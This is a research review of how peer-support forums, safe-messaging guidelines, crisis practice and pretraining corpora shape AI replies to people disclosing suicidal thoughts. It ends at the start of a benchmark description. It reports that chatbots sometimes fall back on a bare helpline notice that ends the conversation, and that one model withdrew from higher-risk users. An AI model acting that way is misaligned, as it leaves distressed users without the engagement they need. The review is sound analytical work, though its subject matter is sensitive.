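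The reviewers also disagree about which studies to trust. Dyson and colleagues scored most of the qualitative studies highly and most of the surveys poorly. Marchant and colleagues, using a different checklist, rated 13 of 21 quantitative articles as high quality and none of the 18 qualitative ones. Dyson and colleagues gave two of the SharpTalk articles full marks and drew evidence of normalization from one of them. Marchant and colleagues rated both articles "low" and classed the findings of that same article as positive. Both descriptions of the findings can be accurate, because members supported one another and also treated self-harm as routine.

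In *‘Care’ Beyond Reducing Harm*, Wadsworth (2025) disputes the UK Online Safety Act's distinction between posts oriented toward recovery and posts that encourage self-harm. Someone who still self-harms, and is neither trying to stop nor urging others to start, fits neither category.

### Why a warm tone reveals so little

If someone says they can't go on, the reply "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting, and nobody here is going to judge you" would fit in on a peer-support forum, a recovery forum or a "pro-choice" forum. The difference comes later, when someone on a peer-support or recovery forum might ask whether the person has told anyone, while someone on a "pro-choice" forum might offer to respect whatever the person decides.

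Tone differs between the communities on average. Van den Nest, Till and Niederkrotenthaler, in *Comparing indicators of suicidality among users*, counted words in 1,200 threads from seven German-language boards. People on the pro-suicide boards used fewer words about emotions and social life, and more about death and aggression, than people on the other boards. But word counts can't distinguish a kind reply that encourages someone to stay alive from an equally kind one that accepts their death, and an average is a poor guide to any single reply.

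Positive language can accompany greater danger. Kelly (2025), in *Mixed Methods Analysis of User Engagement, Linguistic Indicators, and Psychological Associations*, analyzed 10,646 posts from an uncensored suicide forum. Posts with a more positive tone drew more responses, and farewell posts were more positive than posts in which people vented. On a forum that treats suicide as a choice, selecting training examples by popularity, as *LLUMI* did, could favor replies that approve of a person's decision to die. This is an inference, since Kelly measured responses to posts and didn't rank the replies.

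Vocabulary can be a misleading guide to a community's norms. *Norms Matter* (Chancellor, Hu and De Choudhury, 2018) compared comments in a pro-eating-disorder community and an ordinary weight-loss community on Reddit. The two used largely similar words, but modeling the context in which each word appeared showed differences that pointed to different norms of behavior. The word "acceptance" is also ambiguous. *‘Not letting them set the music’*, a study of coping in an online support community, found attitudes ranging from resisting suicidal thoughts to accepting them. One commenter doubted that anyone can just get rid of such thoughts, and advised the poster not to listen to them and to find something enjoyable to do. Accepting that these thoughts will return is a way of living with them, which is very different from accepting a plan to act on them.

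Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues come closest to measuring which parts of a reply matter. They judged whether the person who started each thread had improved psychologically by its end, and related this to the replies. Their results are odds ratios,

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the probability of improvement when replies contain a given element and p₀ is the probability when they don't. After adjustment for other factors, the ratio was 4.10 for constructive advice, 2.30 for alternatives to suicide, 2.22 for sympathy and 1.60 for active listening. If 20% of people improved without constructive advice, for example, a ratio of 4.10 would imply that about 51% improved with it.

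Sympathy was therefore associated with improvement in its own right, and so were replies that suggested something else to do or consider. The ranking is less certain than it appears, because the estimate for constructive advice could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.40 to 7.03. People who were already recovering may also have written posts that were easier to answer constructively. Even so, a developer who selected replies only for sympathy would leave out advice and alternatives, and could include sympathetic replies that accept the person's plan.

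## What do safe-messaging guidelines ask for, and how good is their evidence?

Safe-messaging guidelines are expert advice on how to write or talk publicly about suicide and self-harm without increasing anyone's risk. They are mostly meant for communicating with an audience, such as a newspaper's readers or the followers of a teenager who posts a video. Replying to one person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is a different task, and crisis counselors follow rules that partly conflict with these guidelines.

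### What the guidelines recommend

*Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth version of the World Health Organization's (WHO) advice to journalists and others who speak publicly about suicide. WHO asks them to leave out the method, the location and the contents of any note, to keep stories about suicide out of the most prominent positions, and not to blame a death on a single cause. It also asks them not to present suicide as a solution to problems or a common reaction to hardship. It recommends telling stories of people who coped with suicidal thoughts and saying where readers can get help. It suggests listing only a few services, because a long list may leave readers unsure which to choose.

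WHO prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide", which suggests a crime, and "suicide attempt" to "unsuccessful suicide", which implies that death was a desirable outcome. Although its own guidance ends with a list of myths and facts, WHO also recommends leading with facts and leaving myths out where possible, because readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths.

*#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) is for people aged 12 to 25 who post, read or reply to messages about suicide and self-harm on social media. It is the second edition of guidelines from Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organization. Like guidelines for journalists, it asks young people to leave out methods and emphasize help, hope and recovery when they tell their own stories.

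The guidelines also explain how to reply to someone at risk. They suggest acknowledging the person's feelings, mentioning what in the post was worrying, expressing care, and letting the person explain in their own words. They advise against accusing the person of seeking attention or pointing out that others have it worse. If somebody's life is in immediate danger, getting help matters more than keeping a secret. For self-harm, Thorn and colleagues add that a friend can suggest alternatives, praise progress and treat a relapse as a normal part of recovery.

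Nobody has to reply, however. A young person can leave a single comment with good wishes and links to helplines, or end a conversation at any time and suggest professional help. Thorn and colleagues say ending the conversation is especially important if the other person seems more distressed or at greater risk. The advice makes sense for a helper who may be 15 and alone, but it means the conversation may end when the other person is in more danger.

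Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) chose the recommendations in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* through a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposed statements over several rounds. They drew up 454 items from published literature, discussions with young people, policymakers and social media companies, and comments from the raters. A panel of 29 suicide prevention professionals and another of 74 young people rated the items. The team accepted the 191 items that at least 80% of each panel approved.

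The guidelines record informed opinion, and Robinson and colleagues say that such guidelines still need testing. Only 43 of the 74 young people completed the second round. The published guide marks items that reached consensus with an asterisk, but the advice to end a conversation when risk increases doesn't have one.

### Harmful coverage and the Werther effect

The media rules are mainly meant to prevent imitation. Researchers call a rise in suicides following a publicized suicide the Werther effect, named for the hero of a novel by Goethe. Readers across Europe reportedly died by suicide in imitation of him, and several countries banned the book.

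The sociologist David Phillips published stronger evidence in 1974. According to WHO, he found that a suicide made the front page of the American press in 33 months of a 20-year period, and that the number of suicides rose in 26 of those months. If the stories had made no difference, the number should have risen in about half of the months, and the probability of a rise in at least 26 would be less than one in a thousand.

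More than 100 studies have followed, and many compare the number of suicides after a story with the number expected without it:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths.

The difficulty is estimating how many suicides to expect, as *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* shows. Suicides in the United States are seasonal, with the fewest in February, and the total had been rising from year to year. A rise in August 2014, when Williams died, would mean little unless it exceeded both the usual summer increase and the long-term trend. WHO reports that it did, with 1,841 more deaths than expected by December, an increase of about 10%.

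Combining the better studies, WHO estimates that suicides rise by an average of 13% in the one to two months after sensational reporting of a celebrity's suicide. Deaths by the reported method rise by about 30%. These estimates come from a meta-analysis of 31 studies with data from 1947 to 2016, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. If 1,000 people would otherwise have died by suicide in that period, a 13% increase means 130 more deaths. The increase usually peaks within three days. No matching decrease follows, which suggests that these deaths would not have happened a little later anyway.

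Researchers can't assign celebrity deaths at random, so some of the increase might come from grief rather than press coverage. Two findings suggest that the coverage itself plays a part. After one celebrity suicide in Austria, the increase was larger in regions where the country's biggest newspaper had more readers. In the United States, the first death in a cluster of youth suicides was often linked to newspaper stories that were more prominent, explicit and detailed.

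The size of the effect is less certain. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* points out that researchers often choose which deaths to examine, and may pick those that seemed to have an impact. Estimates from longer series vary widely. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found that suicides in South Korea between 2005 and 2018 rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of celebrity suicides. The review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* gives an immediate rise of 4.7% in Japan after reports on 109 celebrity suicides. It adds that imitation occurs mainly after the deaths of entertainers and political figures.

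Most of this evidence therefore concerns prominent news about admired people. A comment on a forum reaches far fewer readers, and a chatbot's reply usually reaches one. WHO describes research on the effects of online depictions as very limited. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* discusses interviews about 35 adolescents who had died by suicide. Relatives and others who knew them thought that support and recovery stories on social media had helped, while imitation and cyberbullying might have done harm. These are the impressions of bereaved people, who can't know what helped or harmed the adolescents. The rule against giving details of methods is the easiest to apply to a private conversation, because such details could help a person act on suicidal thoughts regardless of how many others read them.

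### Stories of coping and the Papageno effect

Researchers call the protective effect of stories about coping the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives. The original study, led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, found that reports about people who had coped with a crisis were associated with fewer suicides in areas where they reached a large share of the population.

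Eight randomized trials have since found that material about coping and prevention, including videos and educational websites, has protective effects. A meta-analysis of such trials found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable audiences. Because the trials were randomized, they are better evidence of cause than the celebrity studies, but they measured suicidal thoughts rather than deaths.

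The most striking figures on deaths concern a song by the American rapper Logic, whose title was the phone number of the national suicide prevention lifeline. Over the 34 days when the song drew the most attention, the lifeline received over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%). The song both told a hopeful story and gave out a number, so we can't tell which accounts for its apparent success. Something else in those weeks could also have contributed.

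WHO's account of this research isn't independent, because Niederkrotenthaler shared lead responsibility for the 2023 guidance and worked on many of the studies behind it. Most of the studies also come from high-income countries. Young adults in India who took part in *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* found ordinary coverage sensational and disturbing, and welcomed material about hope and recovery. This suggests that such stories would be acceptable there, but it isn't evidence that they would prevent suicides.

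### Whether the guidelines work

The best-known success was in Vienna, where researchers introduced reporting guidelines after dramatic coverage of suicides in one public setting. Sensational coverage declined, suicides in that setting fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. But this is a before-and-after comparison in a single city, and changes in coverage of one setting seem unlikely to explain all of the citywide decline.

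*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, news stories were 1.56 times as likely to educate readers accurately about suicide and its prevention, and 1.33 times as likely to leave out the method. Estimates for many of the other recommendations were favorable but imprecise. Only three of the studies measured suicides, so the evidence that guidelines change what journalists write is stronger than the evidence that they reduce suicides.

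Tests of #chatsafe are at an earlier stage. Orygen's *Social media the right place for suicide prevention education, study finds* (2021) describes a study that followed 189 young people during a 12-week social media campaign based on the first edition. Participants became more willing to intervene when someone seemed suicidal, and more confident about doing so. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six-hour workshops attended by 107 young people. Confidence rose among the 87 who completed surveys before and after. The surveys relied on self-ratings, and the evaluation had no comparison group.

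Two trials should provide better evidence. As of October 2026, the team was preparing the results of an Australian randomized trial for publication. A Dutch trial, 113 Suicide Prevention's *Chatsafe Netherlands*, began in April 2024 with a target of 400 participants. Both trials test whether young people learn to communicate more safely, but not whether their replies make a distressed person safer.

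### What crisis practice adds

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, summarizes crisis practice for people who build chatbots. It describes an approach some crisis lines use, called "question, persuade, refer". The helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and directs them to it. People with no clinical background can learn to do this, including asking the direct questions.

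The answers matter because a vague statement like "I don't really want to be here anymore" might express a passing wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or a plan the person has begun to prepare. Clinicians use structured questions, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to tell these apart.

Even careful questioning can't predict who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. People labeled low risk can also die soon afterward if they have kept their suicidal thoughts to themselves. The questions are more useful for deciding what to do next.

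One possible next step is a safety plan, which the person and the helper write together. It lists signs that a crisis is coming, things the person can do to cope, people who can support them, emergency contacts, and ways to put dangerous means out of reach. Someone might write that a second night without sleep is a bad sign, that walking the dog helps, and that a cousin answers the phone late at night. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that telling someone to call 988 isn't a safety plan.

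Crisis practice also favors the warm handoff, in which a helper connects someone directly to the next source of care instead of passing on contact details. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A helpline number alone may be useless to people who avoid helplines because they fear a police visit or involuntary psychiatric hospitalization.

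### Does asking about suicide plant the idea?

Both sets of guidelines reject the idea that asking someone about suicide is dangerous. WHO says that talking openly doesn't lead someone to take their life, and may give them other options or time to reconsider. Thorn and colleagues say that using the word "suicide" and asking a person directly about suicidal thoughts don't increase distress or the risk of harm. Both present these claims as established fact in their lists of myths, without citing particular studies there.

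The workshops that La Sala and colleagues evaluated offer some indirect support. Participants spent much of a day discussing suicide and self-harm, and almost two-thirds of them had had suicidal thoughts at some point. The researchers recorded no adverse events. But the participants had volunteered, staff watched for signs of distress, and a group discussion differs from a stranger's question during a crisis.

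Even so, the second edition of #chatsafe doesn't recommend asking about suicide. The original edition did, but neither panel gave the item enough support in the update. Robinson and colleagues suggest that items like this may have failed because they don't suit most situations, and they regret the lack of guidance on how to ask someone online. The second edition still explains that asking is safe, so the panels may have dropped the item more because of what they wanted to expect of young people than because of any danger in the question.

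### Testing conversation against referral

*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a French trial that is comparing continued conversation with referral. The trial planned to recruit 386 people aged 18 to 25 who had recently had suicidal thoughts and had contacted a prevention service through Facebook Messenger. Half exchange messages with nurses or psychologists, who offer support, assess the risk, provide counseling and gradually guide them toward care. The other half receive information about conventional mental health resources.

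The main outcome is how much the intensity of suicidal thoughts falls over three months, measured on the Columbia scale. The researchers will also compare suicide attempts and use of health services. They had recruited 375 people by December 2025 and expect to publish the first results in early 2027.

Morgiève and colleagues expect conversation to do better than contact details alone, which don't remove the personal obstacles to seeking help. They argue that someone who can't ask for help offline is unlikely to phone a service just because its number appears on a screen. They also cite evidence that people become less likely to seek help as their distress increases. If so, a bare referral relies on people to seek help themselves when they are least able to.

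The trial is also limited because participants know which kind of help they are getting and had all already decided to contact a service. The intervention combines several elements, so a good result wouldn't show whether the questions, the companionship or the guided referral had helped. Trained clinicians write the messages, so it's unclear how much of any benefit would carry over to a volunteer or a chatbot.

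### Where public messaging and crisis practice conflict

The table compares three ways of answering the same disclosure: "I don't really want to be here anymore, and I haven't told anyone." The replies are invented examples.

| Approach | Possible reply | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-support norms | "I'm so sorry. I kept it to myself for ages too. I can't promise it gets better, but telling my sister helped me a bit. What's been going on?" | Sympathy, personal experience, gentle encouragement to tell someone, an open question | A direct question about suicide, a check for immediate danger, a crisis service |
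| Formulaic helpline notice | "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. You are not alone. Please call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline." | General sympathy, a service that is open day and night | A response to the person's secret, any question, any help for someone who won't call |
| Crisis practice | "Thank you for telling me, especially when you haven't told anyone else. When you say you don't want to be here, are you thinking about suicide?" | Recognition of the disclosure, a direct question, a reason to keep talking | Personal experience; safety planning and a connection to further help, which depend on the answer and come next |

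A reply from a pro-self-harm community could open as warmly as the peer's and then treat dying as the person's own choice.

The helpline notice follows nearly everything in the public guidelines. It gives no method, doesn't sensationalize, and points to a reliable service. A journalist can do little more at the end of a newspaper article, since they can't ask each reader how they are. In a private conversation, the same notice can end the exchange, and Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that a chatbot gives adequate support if it immediately stops and displays a crisis number.

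A brief referral is reasonable when the person replying can't safely do more. *Design Guidelines for Online Health Forums* (Marshall, Caton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forums which don't allow discussion of suicide link to a service that does, so that people don't feel dismissed. The permission to leave after a single comment is also meant for helpers with limited time and strength. A chatbot doesn't get tired or upset, so that reason doesn't apply to it, although its developers may have other reasons to limit what it does.

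Under the guidelines, public writing should leave out the details of how someone died or planned to die. But a crisis counselor may need to ask whether a person has a plan, and then help them put the means out of reach. The counselor can do this without giving dangerous information, but a crude rule against mentioning methods would block the question too.

Like "acceptance", "normalizing" is ambiguous. WHO warns against making suicide seem a common reaction to life's difficulties, whereas Thorn and colleagues count normalizing experiences as a possible benefit of safe personal stories. A reply is consistent with both if it treats having painful thoughts as normal, but not suicide itself.

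WHO asks that every story about suicide include information about where to get help, so helpline notices accompany much public writing on the subject. A model trained on such text could learn to produce a notice whenever suicide comes up, even when someone is waiting for an answer. This is an inference, but it suggests that a formulaic reply could come from careful public writing as well as from a company's instructions.

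## How much of this conversation enters pretraining data, and in what form?

Perhaps 1% or fewer of the pages in large public web corpora promote self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse, and a similar share discuss them without promoting them. These figures come from an audit of whole pages. Nobody appears to have counted conversations, so estimates of how much peer support or pro-self-harm talk a model learns from must rest on broader categories. How developers process these conversations is better documented, at least for open models. Their software often deletes short replies and sometimes separates a reply from the message it answered.

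### Pages that promote or discuss self-harm

For the audit, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages copied by automated crawlers, and C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up corpora made from it. The researchers had GPT-4o label every sampled page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical text discusses a harm, as a clinical guide does, and toxic text promotes it. The table gives the results for self-inflicted harm.

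| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

FineWeb has a higher rate of toxic pages than the raw Common Crawl archive, and self-inflicted harm is its largest toxic category. The pages removed during cleaning may partly explain this. Common Crawl contains more shopping pages, while FineWeb has a larger share of pages about health and society. According to Mendu and colleagues, C4 and FineWeb also filter out pages using lists of hateful and sexual words, which would miss most writing about self-harm.

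The category covers extreme dieting and substance abuse as well as suicide and self-injury. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together made up 91% of the toxic cases, but the audit doesn't report them separately.

Counting suicidal ideation as toxic could mislabel supportive conversations. A thread on a peer-support forum contains suicidal ideation because someone has disclosed it, and everyone replying may be trying to keep that person alive, but the classifier had to choose one label for the whole page. The study's examples of topical text are recovery programs, clinical guidelines and rehabilitation resources, none of which are conversations. Some of the "toxic" pages could therefore show people asking for help and getting it, though checking this inference would require reading the pages.

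### Correcting the count

The classifier makes mistakes in both directions. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that really are toxic, was 0.59 for self-inflicted harm. Its recall, the share of toxic pages that it flags, was 0.83. A simple correction is

corrected share = reported share × precision / recall.

For FineWeb this gives 1.6% × 0.59 / 0.83, or about 1.1%. The same correction gives about 0.6% for Common Crawl and 0.3% for C4.

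These corrected figures are shaky because human experts labeled only 12 of the 491 test pages as toxic for self-inflicted harm. The classifier found 10 of the 12, a recall of 0.83. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed the recall to 0.92 or 0.75.

Precision is a bigger worry because it depends on the mix of pages. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 479 test pages, or 1.5%. If it did so as often on FineWeb, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 1.6%. The false alarm rate on ordinary pages must be lower, because the classifier flagged only 0.4% of C4, but nobody has measured it. The researchers chose the test pages to represent every kind of harm, so the set probably contains more confusing cases than a random sample of the web.

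The audit also counts pages rather than tokens, so a forum thread with 80 replies counts the same as a two-line page, though it contributes far more training text. Even so, 1% of a billion-page corpus would be ten million pages, so a model trained on one of these corpora has very likely seen a lot of this kind of text.

### How base models continue such pages

Mendu and colleagues also tested whether base models produce this kind of text. They took 10,376 passages from the audited pages, split each one in two, and had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue the first part for 200 tokens. The same classifier labeled the continuations.

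When the opening was safe or topical, the models continued it into toxic text about self-inflicted harm 14.8% of the time, the highest rate of the five categories. The rate was 13.7% for ideological harm, which includes misinformation, and 7.3% for hate and violence, the lowest. Toxic openings led to toxic text about self-inflicted harm 72% of the time.

The models can evidently write this kind of page, sometimes without a harmful opening. But the researchers cut each passage at a point chosen to maximize the risk of a toxic continuation, so 14.8% is not the rate for ordinary text. The classifier's false alarms also affect this figure. Some passages may also have been in the models' training data, in which case a model could be partly recalling the original page.

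The openings were excerpts from web pages rather than messages from a user. The test therefore supports the claim that models learn during pretraining how such pages continue, but it doesn't show how a model would answer someone who discloses distress.

### How much of the web is people replying to one another

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) roughly measure how much forum talk a web corpus contains. They trained small classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and applied them to a 200-billion-token corpus made from Common Crawl. Discussion forums and sites like Reddit fall under the "comment section" format, sites such as Quora under the Q&A forum format, and mental health under the health topic.

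They then examined how two popular quality filters, which score each page and keep the highest-scoring ones, affect this mix. FineWeb-Edu scores pages on educational value. The DCLM filter favors pages that resemble a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Share of the corpus | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
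| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The choice between these filters affects how much a model learns from people talking to one another, though developers probably don't intend it to. Comment sections make up nearly three times as large a share of the text selected by the DCLM filter as of the text selected by FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu more than doubles the share of health pages and nearly halves the share of comment sections, so a model trained on its selection would presumably learn about distress more from articles and less from peers.

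The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much text consists of forum discussions about health. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, so multiplying the two shares gives a reasonable approximation:

8.3% × 6.5% ≈ 0.5%.

The same calculation gives about 0.6% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 0.9% after the DCLM filter, although filtering might make topic and format less independent. Most of these health discussions would be about subjects other than crisis, such as back pain, diets or sick pets (the health category includes veterinary science). But a thread about unbearable loneliness might be classified under "social life", which the FineWeb-Edu filter cuts from 4.8% to 1.3%. Conversations about suicide and self-harm are therefore probably a small fraction of 1% of the text, though even 0.1% of a corpus of trillions of tokens is billions of tokens.

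### What Dolma did to Reddit conversations

The most detailed public account of how forum conversations become training data is now a piece of history. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe a three-trillion-token corpus that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization, built for its first OLMo models. It included about 80 billion tokens from Reddit, or a little under 3% of the total. These came from posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023, and the team's software removed:

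- comments shorter than 500 characters and posts shorter than 400;
- comments with fewer than three votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes;
- anything that its author had deleted or labeled as adult content, or that moderators had removed;
- everything from 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of adult content;
- any post or comment that appeared to contain a phone number, an email address or an internet address identifying a computer.

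The team did not design these rules with crisis conversations in mind, and nobody has measured how they affect such conversations. What follows is an inference from the earlier findings about r/SuicideWatch and assumes that the forum wasn't on the block list. If it was, Dolma's Reddit data would contain none of its posts.

The median comment on r/SuicideWatch has 11 words, or around 60 characters, so the length rule would delete most replies. The median post has 94 words, probably a little over 400 characters, so about half of the posts would pass. The remaining replies would be long, such as detailed advice or an account of the commenter's own recovery, and would include almost none of the brief validation that makes up so much of peer support.

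The vote rule would probably have a similar effect. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to avoid comments deep in a thread, which tend to get few votes, and comments likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. In a crisis thread, the back-and-forth between the original poster and one patient stranger is both deep in the thread and emotionally charged.

The block list included forums that Reddit had banned, so it probably removed some pro-self-harm communities along with the pornography.

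Dolma also separated Reddit posts from their replies. The team chose this format after training small models, with 1.2 billion parameters, on three versions of the data. One version kept whole threads together, another joined the comments into a dialogue but left out the post, and the third treated every post and comment as a separate document. The third version did best on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, though none of the tests measured how the models replied to people. The team suspected that the artificial formatting needed to join the pieces had hurt the other two.

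In terms of the training objective, if d is a disclosure and r is a reply to it, training on a whole thread raises

log p(d) + log p(r | d),

while training on separate documents raises

log p(d) + log p(r).

The second expression has no term linking the reply to the disclosure. A model trained this way learns how distressed people write and how supportive people write, but not that the supportive writing is a response to the distressed writing. It would still learn some of this connection, because a long reply often restates the problem it is answering. It could also learn the connection elsewhere.

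Ordinary web pages can also preserve these exchanges, since a saved forum page usually has the replies below the post. Dolma contained more than two trillion tokens of web pages, but another of the team's rules deleted any paragraph that didn't end in punctuation. Many people leave the final period off a short, informal reply, so this rule could have removed "you're not alone" from a thread and kept the punctuated paragraph of advice beneath it.

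### What current open corpora contain

Later models from the same institute have no separate Reddit source in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, lists seven sources for OLMo 2: general web pages, academic papers, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedias, and software code.

This narrows the possible sources of OLMo-2-32b's withdrawal from users who showed more signs of risk. The model could have learned this behavior from forum threads, but only from those among its web pages, since it had no separate source of threads. Those pages went through the DCLM filter, which increases the share of comment sections, so they may well have included many threads.

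*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer corpus, in which web pages make up about three-quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens. The team sorted these pages into Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic, and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. They did not sort by format, so they did not separate forum threads about depression from hospital pages about it.

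The scores came from a classifier trained to recognize good text from chatbot conversations and answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It probably gives low scores to threads of short, misspelled messages of support. Comment sections still became more common under the similar DCLM filter, possibly because long explanatory threads scored well enough to make up for this. Olmo 3's data is public, so researchers could settle the question by counting the support threads in it.

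Olmo 3's midtraining data includes Reddit posts and comments rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The team selected forums on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the rewriting. The resulting 5.9 billion tokens make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. Support forums are unlikely to be among the sources, and the multiple-choice format would preserve little of how people replied to each other.

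The midtraining mix also contains 1.1 billion tokens from a collection of instructions with model answers, so Olmo 3's base model has been trained on assistant-style answers before post-training begins. If researchers compared its replies to disclosures with those of the finished assistant, they couldn't attribute the way the base model replies to the web alone. A version saved before midtraining would make a better comparison, and the team has released those versions.

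### Whether helpline notices survive

A model can learn helpline notices from news stories only if the notices remain after developers clean the data. Developers routinely delete repeated text, and a notice counts as repeated text if a newspaper prints it under every story about suicide.

In Dolma, an early step removed very common paragraphs from the web pages, and a later one removed paragraphs that exactly matched one already in the corpus. If a newspaper always used the same wording in a separate paragraph, at most a few copies would remain. The software also replaced phone numbers on web pages with a placeholder. It deleted pages with more than five phone numbers, email addresses or similar details, so it could have deleted an international list of helplines.

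The rule for Reddit was stricter, since a single phone number got the whole comment deleted. The American suicide lifeline used a ten-digit number until 988 became available in July 2022, so for nearly all of the period Dolma covers, the rule would have removed any comment that gave the number. Comments encouraging someone to tell a friend or see a doctor could stay. If a model learned anything about referral from Dolma's Reddit data, it would have been closer to peer encouragement than to a standard hotline notice.

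Olmo 3's software instead looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which is about 500 characters of English. "You are not alone. Please call or text 988" is far shorter, so it would normally stay in the data no matter how many pages include it. The software would normally remove a long repeated footer listing several services, and it would also remove a short notice that sat between two long repeated passages. It's unclear whether one copy of each passage remains, because the main text of *Olmo 3* describes keeping at least one and its appendix describes removing them all.

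Deleting repeated text therefore leaves fewer identical notices but doesn't eliminate the pattern. Writers also reword the notice between stories, and software that looks for exact repeats won't catch those versions.

### Licensed data and closed laboratories

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots may have much better Reddit data than any open corpus contains. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit changed its site to block most automated crawlers and now requires AI companies to buy licenses, as Google and OpenAI have done. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement lets it train models on Reddit's content.

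Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider* reports that Reddit disclosed licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million before its stock market debut. Reddit signed them in January 2024 for terms of two to three years, so the last of them should be close to expiring. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* describes early talks about replacement contracts with variable prices. By July 2026, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), Reddit was debating whether to renew its $60 million deal with Google because AI answers in search results were reducing visits to its site.

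Reddit has also sued companies that it says took its data without a license. In its case against Anthropic, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge found the company bound by Reddit's user agreement. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's software visited the site 100,000 times. In a separate case, Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a judge let most of Reddit's claims proceed against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content for sale to Perplexity, an AI search company. Neither ruling decides whether or how anyone used conversations from support forums.

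The form of the licensed data could matter as much as the amount. Sacra notes that Google gets structured, up-to-date access through Reddit's own data service, and that Reddit's text is appealing partly for its long threads, replies and votes. A licensee could therefore keep each disclosure together with its answers, which Dolma did not do, and favor the answers that members voted up. It could also leave out every forum about suicide. It isn't clear from the reported terms which of these Google or OpenAI does.

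In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues criticized the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude for disclosing almost nothing about their pretraining data, including its size. Many developers of downloadable models also keep their data private. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this hampers research on later training, because researchers can't tell what a model had already learned.

The percentages from open corpora therefore can't be applied directly to ChatGPT, where most of the documented disclosures take place. They describe what a company could collect from the web. OpenAI could have kept more of the crisis conversations than Dolma contains, or removed them all.

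## What do models say today when a user discloses distress?

Most current models respond to a disclosure of distress with sympathy, avoid lecturing, and suggest contacting someone. They are less reliable at calming the person, offering help that fits the situation, or inviting the person to keep talking. Four recent tests support this description, although they measure different things and use partly conflicting standards for a good reply.

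### How well models score

The most detailed of the tests is DistressBench, which Rein and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of its 718 English conversations, which range from loneliness and grief to psychosis and suicide planning. In 299 of them the user sends a single message, and in nearly all the others the user sends three. For each conversation, a clinician revised a model's draft list of things a good reply should do, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is

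score = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a list had only two items, acknowledging the person's pain (weight 12) and giving the 988 number (weight 18). A reply that did only the first would score 12/30, or 40%.

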